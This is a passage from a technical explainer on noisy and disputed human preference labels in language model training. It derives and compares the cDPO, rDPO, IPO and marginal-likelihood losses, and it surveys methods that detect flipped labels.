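Jafari and colleagues gave their three psychiatrists 90 minutes of joint training before the scoring and interviewed each one for 45 to 60 minutes afterwards. The psychiatrists disagreed most on "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", which was meant to measure how clearly an answer states the limits of a language model. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 out of 5, including 163 of the 170 answers that another psychiatrist gave a 4.

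In interviews, the psychiatrists explained the rules behind these scores. The strict one gave high marks only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. People don't always describe their own reasoning accurately, but lapses of attention can't easily explain a 96% pattern in the scores.

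*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls variation from inattention, unclear guidelines and similar faults "noise", and variation from personal beliefs and experience "signal". The two psychiatrists' disagreement fits both categories, because they had principled reasons for their standards but the guidelines also left room for both. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates systematic variation from random variation, since a model can learn only the systematic kind. By that distinction, the strict psychiatrist's scores contain a pattern that a model could learn, whereas a random flip model would treat them as random errors.

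A repeat test wouldn't detect the problem either. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each can apply that reading consistently. The remedy in that case is to rewrite the instructions, because giving one rater less weight would only favour the other raters' readings.

### What a label is supposed to be

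Whether the strict psychiatrist made 332 errors depends on what the researchers wanted from the scores. If they wanted explicit disclaimers, the lenient psychiatrist was wrong instead. Coyne distinguishes three roles for a rater's judgement, and "the true preference" in a flip model means something different in each. A hypothetical rater who sides with the minority on every pair that splits 84 to 16 illustrates how the roles differ.

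A label can be evidence about a fact, such as which of two answers gives the right dose of a drug. A wrong label is then an error, and a developer has good reason to discount raters who often make them. Majority votes help if the raters err independently. With flip rates of 16%, the majority of three raters is right 93% of the time. But the majority can still be wrong, and the rater in the minority may be the only pharmacist. Coyne says that developers should choose raters for their knowledge in such cases. By the same reasoning, they should base any discount on how raters do on questions with known answers, where possible.

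A developer may also want to learn what a community thinks. In that case, the 84–16 split is the quantity to estimate, and a sincere minority label accurately reports one person's view. Discounting everyone in the minority would push the estimate toward 100–0. Coyne recommends using a representative group of raters and recording the percentage on each side instead of a single winner.

Alternatively, a label can be an **extension of the designers' own judgement**. The designers can't read every answer, so they hire people to choose as the designers would. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, whose developers wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". A rater's reliability is then how often they match the designers, who may overrule any label they disagree with. The designers can discount our minority rater if they side with the 84%,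 but they should discount the majority, however thoughtful, if they side with the 16%.

Finally, a label can carry **the rater's own authority**, like a vote. Coyne thinks a rater has this authority only as a member of a group that was chosen at random or otherwise represents the population, and only if the designers consent to be bound by the group. He calls such a group a "mini-legislature". One objection is that raters can't have independent authority when the company sets their questions and can dismiss them. Coyne replies that governments also create agencies and then let them make their own decisions.

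On this view, a minority label is not an error. The majority may still win, but people who lose a vote haven't voted incorrectly, and discounting a rater for being in the minority takes away part of their vote. A developer could still weight people unequally for reasons of fairness. Coyne cites jury learning, a 2022 proposal in which a developer states which groups should decide a question and in what proportions, regardless of the raters' reliability. The usual training methods do little to preserve a minority's view. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one answer about as strongly on disputed pairs as on pairs where raters agreed, even when trained on every rater's label instead of the majority's.

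Plain slips are errors on all three accounts. A rater who clicks the wrong button has not reported a fact, followed the designers or cast the vote they meant to. A developer can look for slips without comparing raters. In *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), participants chose suitable actions for a robot in various scenarios and answered the same 20 scenarios twice. Each participant's weight was the proportion of possible actions on which their two answers matched. Under this rule, our minority rater would keep full weight if their answers were consistent, and a rater with inconsistent answers would lose some. The strict psychiatrist would also keep full weight. This is right if the psychiatrists are there to represent a range of professional opinion, but wrong if they are there to apply the researchers' standard.

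Coyne argues that extension and authority are incompatible, because raters who are chosen or corrected to match the designers no longer have an independent voice. If a company recruits a representative sample of the public and then discounts the people who disagree with its staff, the resulting labels no longer represent the public.

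## What does a single flip rate for the whole dataset do to training?

A single flip rate changes how confident the model becomes in training, but it gives no rater more influence than another. If a developer thinks 20% of the labels are wrong, conservative DPO (cDPO) uses that estimate to make the model less confident in every label, whereas robust DPO (rDPO) makes it more confident to compensate for the confidence lost to flipped labels.

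### Deriving the two losses

Write ℓ(h) = −log σ(h) for the DPO loss on a pair whose recorded winner has margin h. Reversing the label changes the sign of the margin, so the loss becomes ℓ(−h). A developer who believes that a label is wrong with probability ε can hedge by training on both versions at once:

cDPO loss = (1 − ε) ℓ(h) + ε ℓ(−h).

Eric Mitchell, a co-inventor of DPO, named the method in a 2023 note, *A Note on DPO with Noisy Preferences and Relationship to IPO*. The formula is a case of label smoothing, an older technique from classification. The developer sets the target probability that the recorded winner is better to 1 − ε instead of 1.

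Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, reach the same formula from the flip model. Under that model, the recorded label has probability (1 − ε)σ(h) + εσ(−h), and the obvious loss is the negative logarithm of this weighted average. Replacing the logarithm of the average with the average of the logarithms gives cDPO, which by Jensen's inequality is never smaller than the original loss. This replacement reverses the correction for flipped labels. With enough data, the original loss would lead the model to the true preference p, while cDPO leaves it further from p than plain DPO does.

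To derive rDPO, look for a loss that equals the clean DPO loss on average, whatever the flips do to individual labels. Try a combination aℓ(h) + bℓ(−h), and let h be the margin of the true winner. With probability 1 − ε the label is correct and the loss is aℓ(h) + bℓ(−h). With probability ε the label is reversed and the loss is aℓ(−h) + bℓ(h). The average is

[(1 − ε)a + εb] ℓ(h) + [(1 − ε)b + εa] ℓ(−h).

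This equals ℓ(h) if the first bracket is 1 and the second is 0. Solving the two equations gives a = (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and b = −ε/(1 − 2ε), so

rDPO loss = [(1 − ε) ℓ(h) − ε ℓ(−h)] / (1 − 2ε).

Statisticians call such a loss unbiased. Substituting a and b back into the average confirms the result. The coefficient of ℓ(−h) is [−ε(1 − ε) + ε(1 − ε)]/(1 − 2ε) = 0. The coefficient of ℓ(h) is [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε), which is 1 because (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε.

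If ε = 0.2 and the true winner has a margin of 3, the DPO loss on a clean label is 0.05. The rDPO loss is −0.95 if the label is correct and 4.05 if it is flipped, so its average is 0.8 × (−0.95) + 0.2 × 4.05 = 0.05. The rDPO loss on any single label is wrong, and the errors cancel only over many labels.

### The gradient weight of each label

Both formulas become simpler with the identity ℓ(−h) = ℓ(h) + h, which holds because σ(h)/σ(−h) = e^h. Substituting it gives

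cDPO loss = ℓ(h) + εh,

rDPO loss = ℓ(h) − εh/(1 − 2ε).

Each method adds a constant multiple of the margin to the plain DPO loss or subtracts one from it. That term has the same slope at every margin, so it shifts every gradient weight by the same amount. The table gives the weights for the question about the South African president, with ε = 0.2 and a model that already favours the Ramaphosa answer with a log-odds of 3.

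| Loss | Gradient weight | Correct label (h = 3) | Flipped label (h = −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | σ(−h) | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| cDPO | σ(−h) − ε | −0.15 | 0.75 |
| rDPO | σ(−h) + ε/(1 − 2ε) | 0.38 | 1.29 |

The flipped label's weight is about 0.9 higher than the correct label's under all three losses, because cDPO subtracts 0.2 from both weights and rDPO adds 0.33 to both. Each adjustment is the same for every label, regardless of how probable the model considers the label or whether it came from a pharmacist or someone clicking at random.

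*RE-PO* (2026), which proposes another method for noisy preferences, criticises standard training for assuming that all labels are clean and equally reliable. cDPO and rDPO allow for flipped labels but still assume that all labels are equally reliable.

The rDPO column may look alarming, since a flipped label pushes the model toward "Jacob Zuma" harder than it would under DPO. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge this. Their answer is that fewer than half of the labels are flipped, so the updates still go in the right direction on average. Suppose 100 raters all prefer the Ramaphosa answer and 20 of their labels flip. The average push toward Ramaphosa is then

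- DPO: 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.95 = −0.15
- cDPO: 0.8 × (−0.15) − 0.2 × 0.75 = −0.27
- rDPO: 0.8 × 0.38 − 0.2 × 1.29 = +0.05

On average, rDPO gives the same push as DPO would on 100 clean labels. Under DPO and cDPO, the flipped labels push the margin back below 3, more strongly under cDPO.

### With many labels, only the confidence changes

Training on a pair settles where the pushes from the two sides balance. Let s be the probability that the model assigns to answer A winning, and c the constant that the loss adds to every weight (0 for DPO, −ε for cDPO, ε/(1 − 2ε) for rDPO). If a share q of the labels favour A, the balance is

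q(1 − s + c) = (1 − q)(s + c), which gives s = q + (2q − 1)c.

Suppose 90% of raters truly prefer A and the flip rate is 20%. The observed share of labels favoring A is q = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. For each target, the last column below gives the factor by which training multiplies the reference model's odds of producing A rather than B when β = 0.1, the default for the DPO Trainer in Hugging Face's TRL library.

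| Loss | Model's probability that A wins | Margin | Factor at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.74 | 1.05 | 35,000 |
| cDPO | 0.644 | 0.59 | 375 |
| rDPO | 0.90 | 2.20 | 3.5 billion |

The factors are so large because they apply to whole answers, whose probabilities are products over hundreds of words. A is the preferred answer in every row. This is true for any pair and any ε below one half, because

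s − ½ = (1 + 2c)(q − ½),

and 1 + 2c is positive for all three losses. The majority of the recorded labels decides which answer wins, and the flip rate decides only how far the model moves toward it.

The formula also shows why cDPO moves in the wrong direction if the aim is to recover p: it smooths data that random flips have already smoothed. Flipping 20% of labels multiplies the distance from ½ by 0.6, which brings 0.90 down to 0.74. cDPO's smoothing multiplies it by 0.6 again, which brings 0.74 down to 0.644. On clean labels, cDPO would have settled at 0.74, where DPO settles on the noisy ones.

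A reward model or a DPO model has to give every answer one score that fits all its comparisons, and flips make those comparisons inconsistent. This would matter little if a developer only wanted the winner of each pair. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A then beats C 98.8% of the time. After 20% of labels flip, these rates become 74%, 74% and 79%. Scores that fit the two 74% rates predict that A beats C 89% of the time, ten points above the 79% in the flipped data.

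DPO has to compromise between these comparisons, and in a large model with many shared parameters this could change the order of some close pairs. rDPO with the right ε restores the probabilities to 90%, 90% and 98.8%, which a single set of scores can fit. Chowdhury and colleagues describe the same problem as a bias in the log-odds.

### With one label, the model may memorise it

Most preference pairs have only one label, so there is no majority to correct a flip. A large language model can memorise such a pair, meaning it can raise that pair's margin independently of all the others. When it does, the three losses behave very differently.

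Under DPO, the gradient weight σ(−h) shrinks as the margin h grows but never reaches zero. The margin can grow without limit, and the model becomes increasingly certain of an answer that one rater chose in a single comparison.

Under cDPO the weight is zero when σ(h) = 1 − ε, or

h = log[(1 − ε)/ε].

At a flip rate of ε = 0.2, the weight is zero when the margin is log 4, about 1.39. Above that, the weight is negative and training pushes the margin back down. If the recorded winner is the wrong answer, "Jacob Zuma", a model that memorises the pair ends up 80% confident in it instead of nearly certain.

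Under rDPO the weight never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.33 in this example. The loss has no minimum, and at large margins it keeps falling below zero by a third of a point for every extra point of margin. A memorised flip therefore does more damage under rDPO than under DPO.

This is consistent with the proof that rDPO is unbiased, because the proof fixes the margin before averaging over the possible flips. Once a model has memorised a label, its margin depends on whether that label was flipped, and the average over flips no longer describes what training does. The proof applies best when many pairs with independent errors determine the same parameters, so that no single label can change the model much.

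Developers can also stop training before the margins become extreme. Hugging Face's default settings are three passes through the data and a very low learning rate. This schedule limits how far a label can move the model, independently of the flip rate.

### What cDPO is good for

cDPO moves the model's probabilities away from the true preferences, so its main use is to limit overconfidence. One label is weak evidence, and an 80% ceiling is a reasonable way to keep it from counting as proof. The ceiling also keeps the model closer to its reference model, much as a higher β would. In the example above, cDPO reduced the margin from 1.05 to 0.59. Raising β from 0.1 to about 0.18 in plain DPO would have changed the odds by the same amount.

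The two adjustments differ across a whole dataset because smoothing shrinks the margin by a larger proportion on lopsided pairs. If 98% of labels favour A, DPO settles at a margin of 3.9 and cDPO with ε = 0.2 at 1.3, a reduction of two thirds. For pairs close to an even split, the reduction is only about 40%. Smoothing therefore removes the most signal from the pairs where raters agree most and caution is least needed.

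The drawback of the ceiling is that it limits learning from correct labels as well as wrong ones. In the table of gradient weights, the correct label had a weight of −0.15, so training on it made the Ramaphosa answer less likely. Liang and colleagues argue that label smoothing only marginally reduces the harm from wrong labels.

#### IPO and the fixed margin

Identity preference optimization (IPO), another method from 2023, limits overconfidence without mentioning flips at all. According to Hugging Face, its inventors argued that DPO's use of log-odds can lead to overfitting. Chowdhury and colleagues give its loss as a squared error:

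IPO loss = (h − ½)².

Every recorded winner gets the same target, a margin of ½, which corresponds to a probability of 62%. A cDPO loss with ε = 0.38 would stop at the same margin on a memorised pair. When a pair has many labels, the labels for A pull the margin toward ½ and the labels for B pull it toward −½, so the margin settles at q − ½, which is 0.24 for the pair with q = 0.74.

IPO stops resembling cDPO when a label contradicts a confident model prediction. The cDPO weight can't exceed 1 − ε, however large the disagreement, but the IPO weight is 1 − 2h, which has no upper limit and reaches 7 at a margin of −3. IPO rarely reaches such a margin if it has kept all the margins near ½ from the start, but the loss itself doesn't limit the weight of a flipped label on an easy pair.

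Chowdhury and colleagues point out that their correction works for other losses too, including IPO. Applying it to the squared error gives

[(1 − ε)(h − ½)² − ε(h + ½)²] / (1 − 2ε) = (h − 1/[2(1 − 2ε)])² + a constant.

The corrected loss is still IPO, but with a larger fixed margin, 0.83 instead of 0.5 when ε = 0.2. Unlike rDPO's loss, it has a minimum even on a memorised pair, so rDPO's unbounded margin comes from combining the correction with DPO's logistic loss.

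Because h is β times a difference in log-ratios, leaving the target at ½ and multiplying β by 1 − 2ε produces the same trained model as correcting IPO for a flip rate of ε. For example, correcting for a 20% flip rate at β = 0.1 is the same as running ordinary IPO at β = 0.06. Developers who tune β for IPO are therefore also searching over global flip rates, even if they don't realize it.

The correction also applies to the older method with a separate reward model, where h is the difference between the model's scores for the two answers. Chowdhury and colleagues extend it to rankings of more than two answers and to preference models that replace the logistic function with a similar curve.

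### The guarantee for rDPO and its cost in data

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that rDPO comes close to the best possible policy if there is enough data. (A policy here is a language model seen as a rule for choosing answers.) The proof needs several assumptions:

- Clean preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.
- Every label flips independently with the same probability, and the developer knows this probability. It is below one half.
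- The policy is log-linear, which means that the log-probability of an answer is a weighted sum of fixed features, apart from a normalising term. Training only the last layer of a language model is roughly like this.
- The weights stay within a fixed bound.
- The answers from the starting model vary along every feature, so that the data contain information about all the weights.

Under these assumptions, and if the sampled pairs also cover every feature, the average reward of the trained policy falls short of the best policy's by at most an amount proportional to

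√(d/n) / (1 − 2ε),

where d is the number of weights and n the number of preference pairs. The constant in front depends on β, on how well the starting model's answers cover the features, and on how large the margins can become.

Assuming bounded weights excludes the runaway margins of the previous examples, and assuming fixed features excludes most real training, in which the whole network changes. Chowdhury and colleagues also bound the error in the weights for neural networks, but that bound includes a term that doesn't shrink to zero as the data grow. The theorem is therefore good evidence that the formula corrects for random flips in a simple model, but weaker evidence that it does so in a large language model with one label per pair.

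To keep the shortfall below a given level, the number of pairs has to grow in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)². Relative to clean data, this is

| Flip rate | Labels needed | What 10,000 noisy labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times as many | 6,400 clean labels |
| 20% | 2.8 times as many | 3,600 |
| 30% | 6.25 times as many | 1,600 |
| 40% | 25 times as many | 400 |

These figures compare upper limits on the error, so they are a rough guide to actual performance. For a simple problem, such as estimating the true preference on one pair from repeated labels, one can calculate exactly how many more labels are needed. If the raters are evenly split, the factors in the table are correct. If 90% prefer A, a flip rate of 20% requires 5.9 times as many labels, because clean labels would mostly agree and the flips make them less consistent.

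The drawback of the corrected loss is its variance. By the earlier identity, the variance caused by flips is ε(1 − ε)h²/(1 − 2ε)². At a margin h of 3, the standard deviation is 2 for a flip rate of 20% and 7.3 for a flip rate of 40%, while the average loss is only 0.05. Chowdhury and colleagues note that the variance stays bounded without the division by 1 − 2ε, and that omitting it doesn't change the best policy. But omitting it also shrinks the average loss in proportion, so the signal is just as hard to detect among the noise.

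Using a single flip rate for the whole dataset can waste information from careful raters. Suppose a rater who never makes a mistake gives 50 labels and a careless rater with a 40% flip rate gives another 50. The average flip rate is 20%, so by the table's rule the 100 labels are equivalent to 36 clean ones. The developer would do better to keep only the careful rater's 50 labels. rDPO can't distinguish the two raters because it receives only the average flip rate.

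### Choosing ε

The theory assumes that the developer knows ε, but in practice nobody does. Chowdhury and colleagues tune it instead. They trained rDPO models on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations with ε at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, then measured how often each model gave the recorded winner a higher implicit reward than the recorded loser on test pairs. The value 0.1 did best, and they used it for both rDPO and cDPO in their later comparison.

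This procedure selects a useful setting but doesn't measure the flip rate. The test counts only which answer the model prefers, and with enough data every value of ε below one half leads to the same preferred answer. The differences between the four models must therefore come from how training behaves with limited data, such as how strongly each loss encourages memorising. The best value was also the lowest in the search.

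Scoring the models by their log-loss on the test labels would be worse, because those labels contain flips too. A model that predicts 0.74 would score better than one that has correctly recovered 0.90, so the comparison would favour plain DPO. A small set of pairs with trustworthy labels would avoid the problem, because the developer could use it to estimate the flip rate directly.

Agreement between raters provides a check on the usual flip rate of 0.1. If independent flips at that rate were the only source of disagreement, two raters would agree on 82% of pairs. Most published agreement rates for choices between two answers are lower, so either the usual setting is too small or a good part of the disagreement reflects real differences in preference.

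#### The effect of a wrong value

The next table uses the earlier pair, with a true preference of 0.90 and a flip rate of 20%, and shows where each loss reaches its minimum if the developer assumes a different rate.

| Assumed flip rate | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 10% | 0.692 | 0.80 |
| 20% (correct) | 0.644 | 0.90 |
| 30% | 0.596 | No limit (formula gives 1.10) |

A wrong flip rate makes cDPO's target margin too small or too large, but the target is always finite. With rDPO, an underestimate removes only part of the distortion, which is still an improvement on DPO. An overestimate is more dangerous because it can push the target probability above 1. This happens at an assumed rate of 30%, where the loss has no minimum and the margin grows as long as training continues, even with unlimited labels.

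rDPO can tolerate a larger overestimate of the flip rate on some pairs than on others. Here the limit on the assumed rate is 26%, the share of recorded labels that favour B. When everyone truly prefers the same answer, the share of labels favouring the other answer equals the true flip rate, so any overestimate leaves the loss without a minimum. Real datasets contain many such easy questions, which is a reason to assume a low rate.

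A flip rate that is correct on average can still be wrong for much of the data. Suppose the careful and careless raters from the earlier example label different sets of pairs, and the developer applies rDPO with ε = 0.2 to all of them. On pairs with a true preference of 0.90, the careful rater's labels show 0.90, which the formula corrects to 1.17, so there is again no limit on how strong the learned preference can become. The careless rater's labels show 0.58, which the formula corrects to only 0.63. The correction therefore exaggerates the preferences that the careful rater recorded accurately and leaves the careless rater's far too weak.

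#### Library settings and a confusion of names

Training libraries leave the correction off unless the developer turns it on. In TRL and PyTorch's `DPOLoss`, ε is set by `label_smoothing`, which defaults to 0. TRL also offers rDPO as the loss type `"robust"`, but a developer who selects it and leaves `label_smoothing` at 0 gets ordinary DPO, because the rDPO formula reduces to DPO at ε = 0. Hugging Face's documentation from August 2026 describes ε as the probability that a label is flipped, requires it to be below 0.5, and gives 0.1 as a typical value.

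cDPO and rDPO are easy to confuse because they share the label_smoothing setting. The March 2026 documentation for Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* explains how to use it for cDPO, then also calls the "robust" option (rDPO) "this conservative loss". But a value of 0.1 lowers every gradient weight by 0.1 under cDPO and raises it by 0.125 under rDPO.

Some later papers print the cDPO formula under the name rDPO, so readers should check the formula before comparing an "rDPO" result with others. rDPO subtracts the second term from the first and divides the result by 1 − 2ε. cDPO adds the two terms and does not divide, as in the PyTorch code. If a paper gives no formula, a graph of the training loss may settle the question, since only the rDPO loss can fall below zero.

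## Can a training loss pick out the individual labels that are wrong?

A training loss can treat a label as suspect when the model in training ranks the two responses the other way. cDPO and rDPO don't do this, because they change the gradient weight of every label by the same amount. The loss that follows directly from the flip model does, but it is only as accurate at finding errors as the model is at ranking responses.

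### The marginal-likelihood loss

Under the flip model, a recorded label is either a verdict that survived, with probability (1 − ε)σ(h), or a reversed one, with probability εσ(−h). The marginal-likelihood loss is the negative logarithm of the sum:

−log[(1 − ε)σ(h) + εσ(−h)].

This loss is much older than DPO. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* traces it to a 1988 paper by J. B. Copas on contaminated yes-or-no data.

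Dividing the first of the two probabilities by their sum gives the posterior probability that the label is correct:

w = (1 − ε)σ(h) / [(1 − ε)σ(h) + εσ(−h)].

The log-odds that a label is correct are h + log[(1 − ε)/ε], where h is the label's margin and ε is the flip rate. At a flip rate of 20%, the second term is 1.39, so a label has a 99% chance of being correct if its margin is 3, 80% if its margin is 0, and 17% if its margin is −3.

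The gradient weight is w − σ(h). It is the slope of log P, where P = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(h) is the probability of the recorded label. The slope of σ(h) is σ(h)σ(−h), so the slope of log P is (1 − 2ε)σ(h)σ(−h)/P. Since w = (1 − ε)σ(h)/P, the difference w − σ(h) is σ(h)[(1 − ε) − P]/P. Substituting (1 − ε) − P = (1 − 2ε)σ(−h) gives the same expression.

The weight also equals wσ(−h) − (1 − w)σ(h), which is the weight DPO would give if the label were copied many times, with a proportion w of the copies left as recorded and the rest reversed. Expectation-maximization (EM) uses this form. It computes w for every label, holds those values fixed while it updates the model, and then computes them again. cDPO trains on the same kind of mixture but sets w to 1 − ε for every label, regardless of the margin.

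The next table compares the four losses at ε = 0.2.

| Loss | Model strongly supports the label (h = 3) | Model is unsure (h = 0) | Model strongly contradicts the label (h = −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| cDPO | −0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| rDPO | 0.38 | 0.83 | 1.29 |
| Marginal likelihood | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

Only the marginal-likelihood loss gives a strongly contradicted label less weight than an uncertain one. The weight peaks at 0.33, at a margin of −0.69, and falls toward zero on both sides. It never becomes negative while ε is below one half, so a label's effect can shrink almost to zero but can't reverse. For the 100 raters who all prefer the Ramaphosa answer, 20 of whose labels flip, the average push at a margin of 3 is 0.8 × 0.035 − 0.2 × 0.119 = +0.004. This is tiny but in the right direction, whereas DPO and cDPO push the other way.

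The weight depends only on the margin and ε, so it still makes no difference who gave the label, unless the developer sets a separate ε for each rater.

At the start of training every margin is 0, so every label has w = 0.8 and the loss behaves exactly like cDPO. It can separate correct labels from flipped ones only after the model has learned something. But a model that has memorised a flipped label may give it a margin of 3, and the formula then gives that label a 99% probability of being correct.

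*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* simulated random label flips with a simple linear model and measured the error in the estimated preferences relative to the size of the true ones. Averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%, this relative error was 0.63 for DPO, 0.41 for rDPO, 0.385 for the marginal-likelihood loss and 0.381 for the paper's own, more elaborate method. Almost all of the improvement came from better estimates of how strong the preferences were. The error in their direction, which determines which answer wins, was about the same for every method.

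### What marks a label as suspect

More recent methods keep the idea of a weight for each label but use different evidence to set it.

#### The type of comparison

FA-DPO, Xu and colleagues' method, uses the marginal-likelihood loss but predicts a separate ε for each comparison from the answers' lengths, perplexity and implicit rewards. These features don't depend on which answer the rater chose, so the predicted ε can mark a pair of long answers as error-prone, but only the margin gives evidence about whether the rater chose wrongly.

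When the predicted flip rate is 0.5, the gradient weight is zero and the label has no effect. Above 0.5 the weight is negative, so training pushes the model toward the response recorded as the loser. At a predicted rate of 0.8, the weight is −0.12 at a margin of 3, −0.30 at a margin of 0 and −0.04 at a margin of −3.

FA-DPO's main test used HH_Golden, a dialogue dataset in which the better answer is usually obvious. With 40% of the training labels flipped, a small model trained with FA-DPO ordered 98.8% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 58.6% for DPO. However, the researchers had generated the flips with a logistic model on the same kinds of features that FA-DPO uses, and flipped every pair whose flip probability exceeded 0.8. FA-DPO was given only the lengths in this test, but the errors, unlike careless clicks, still followed a fixed rule of the form it was built to learn. On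 UltraFeedback with no added flips, FA-DPO raised accuracy from 68.2% to 73.1% but left the win rate of the model's answers at about 67%.

#### Contradiction by the model

ROPO, the method of Liang and colleagues, treats the labels with the highest loss as suspect and discards them until it has removed a fixed share of all labels. The loss rises as the margin falls, so these are the labels that the model contradicts most. The rule is crude because the fixed share may not match the share of labels that are wrong. If 10% of labels are wrong and the developer discards 20%, at least half of the discarded labels were correct. If 40% are wrong and the developer again discards 20%, at least a quarter of the remaining labels are wrong.

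*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) changes the loss. Ordinary DPO minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's predictions are from the data, which a few extreme errors can greatly distort. The paper's method, Hölder-DPO, uses a more general measure, which the paper proves is "redescending", meaning that a mislabelled pair's influence on the trained model eventually shrinks as the pair becomes more extreme. The paper also uses the method to identify the mislabelled pairs. The marginal-likelihood weight similarly falls toward zero at very negative margins.

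*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) allows for ties as well as flips. It takes each label's margin, subtracts a running average over recent batches and divides by the running standard deviation. A high result counts as evidence that the label is correct, a low result that it is flipped, and a result near zero that neither answer is clearly better. The method then mixes three losses in proportion to this evidence: DPO, DPO with the label reversed, and a loss that discourages large margins in either direction.

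Subtracting the average pushes a label below zero if the model supports it less strongly than most, so the label counts as evidence of a flip even though the model supports it. In one of Cho and colleagues' tests, the flipped state received 27% of the total weight although they had flipped only 5% of the labels.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* gives every comparison its own reliability weight, which equals 1 − ε for that comparison. The method starts every weight at 1 and charges a penalty for lowering it:

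1. Train with plain DPO for a while.
2. Divide each label's margin by a measure of how widely the margins are spread. Without this step, margins grow during training and a fixed threshold would flag more and more labels.
3. Keep the weight at exactly 1 if the model agrees with the label or contradicts it only mildly. Lower the weight if the scaled margin is below a threshold.
4. Continue training with these weights, and update them as the margins change.

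The penalty stops growing once a weight is low enough, so in some settings the weight can drop to 0, which reverses the label. The settings in the language-model experiments prevented reversal because no weight could fall below about 0.54, a value at which a label has almost no effect.

#### Stability

A label can also look suspect because the model's preference on that pair is fragile. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reduces the weight of pairs whose margins are "locally brittle", meaning sensitive to small changes to the model in the direction of the current batch. When labels were flipped depending on answer length, an earlier robust loss called Dr.DPO did worse than plain DPO at flip rates of 20% and above. The paper's method declined gradually and remained the most accurate.

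*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* trains a small second network to give each label a weight between 0 and 1, based on the sum and difference of the two answers' implicit rewards. To train this network, the researchers translate prompts from English into Chinese and back, leaving the answers unchanged. After a trial update to the main model, they check whether it prefers the same answer for both versions of a prompt. Labels that make these preferences more consistent gain weight.

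This training signal doesn't need trustworthy labels, but a model can be consistent without being accurate. For example, a model that always favours the longer answer would be perfectly consistent when the prompt is reworded.

The learned weights separated flipped from correct labels better when fewer labels were flipped. On summaries with 20% of labels flipped, the average weight was 0.72 for correct labels and 0.33 for flipped ones. With 40% flipped, the averages were 0.56 and 0.41. On Anthropic's dialogue data the gap was smaller throughout, and at 40% it almost disappeared, with averages of 0.52 for correct labels and 0.50 for flipped ones.

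### How many of the flagged labels are wrong?

A detector can find every error by flagging every label, so to judge one, a developer also needs to know its precision, the proportion of flagged labels that are flipped.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* measured both in simulations that flipped 5% or 10% of labels, all on clear-cut pairs. The table shows the results when clear-cut meant a true margin of at least 3.5, equivalent to a 97% preference for the better answer. Trimmed logistic regression discards the labels that fit worst, much like ROPO. The mean-shift method adjusts each comparison's margin and penalises the total size of the adjustments.

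| Method | Flipped labels found | Correct labels flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed logistic regression | 94% | 0.4% | 95% |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 95% | 0.8% | 91% |
| PLC-DPO | 99% | 15% | 35% |
| Mean-shift | 99% | 35% | 19% |

PLC-DPO and mean-shift found nearly every flip, but most of the labels they flagged were correct. Across all versions of this test, PLC-DPO's precision was between 30% and 37%, and mean-shift's was between 18% and 22%. This is mainly because correct labels are much more common than flipped ones. If 75 labels in 1,000 are flipped, a detector that finds 74 of them but also flags 15% of the 925 correct labels produces 139 false alarms.

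The comparison is a little unfair to PLC-DPO, which doesn't produce yes-or-no decisions, so the researchers counted a label as flagged if "flipped" was its most probable state. Trimmed logistic regression, a much simpler method, was at least as precise as reliability-weighted DPO at nearly every setting. The researchers tuned every method on a separate set of clean labels, which most developers don't have.

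#### Results on a language model

Precision was much lower when the same researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs with labels flipped at random.

| Labels flipped | Flipped labels found | Correct labels flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 11% | 24% |
| 20% | 31% | 11% | 40% |
| 30% | 30% | 13% | 50% |

Flagging labels at random would have given precisions of 10%, 20% and 30%, so the method does better than chance. But reversing the labels it flags would be a mistake. In a dataset of 10,000 labels with 2,000 flipped, these rates would mean about 610 correct flags and 910 false ones, so reversing all the flagged labels would increase the number of wrong labels from 2,000 to about 2,300. Discarding them would be better, but would only reduce the proportion of wrong labels from 20% to about 16%. Giving them less weight, as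 the method does in this experiment, is sensible because at least half the flags are wrong.

Even a model that knew the true preferences exactly couldn't do very well at spotting flipped labels on close pairs. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* proves that if a label is as likely to be flipped as not, such a model's lowest possible error rate in deciding whether it was flipped is 1/(1 + e^d), where d is the size of the true margin. This is 5% at a margin of 3 but 27% at a margin of 1. Classifying every label in a large dataset correctly would require margins of around the natural logarithm of the number of labels. For 20,000 labels that is about 10, which means only about one rater in 20,000 could honestly prefer the other answer.

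With a more realistic flip rate, it is harder to justify suspecting a label on a close pair. If ε = 0.2 and the true margin is 1, a label for the less popular answer still has a 60% probability of being the rater's real verdict. That probability falls below one half only when the model is more than 80% confident in the other answer.

#### Good scores without good detection

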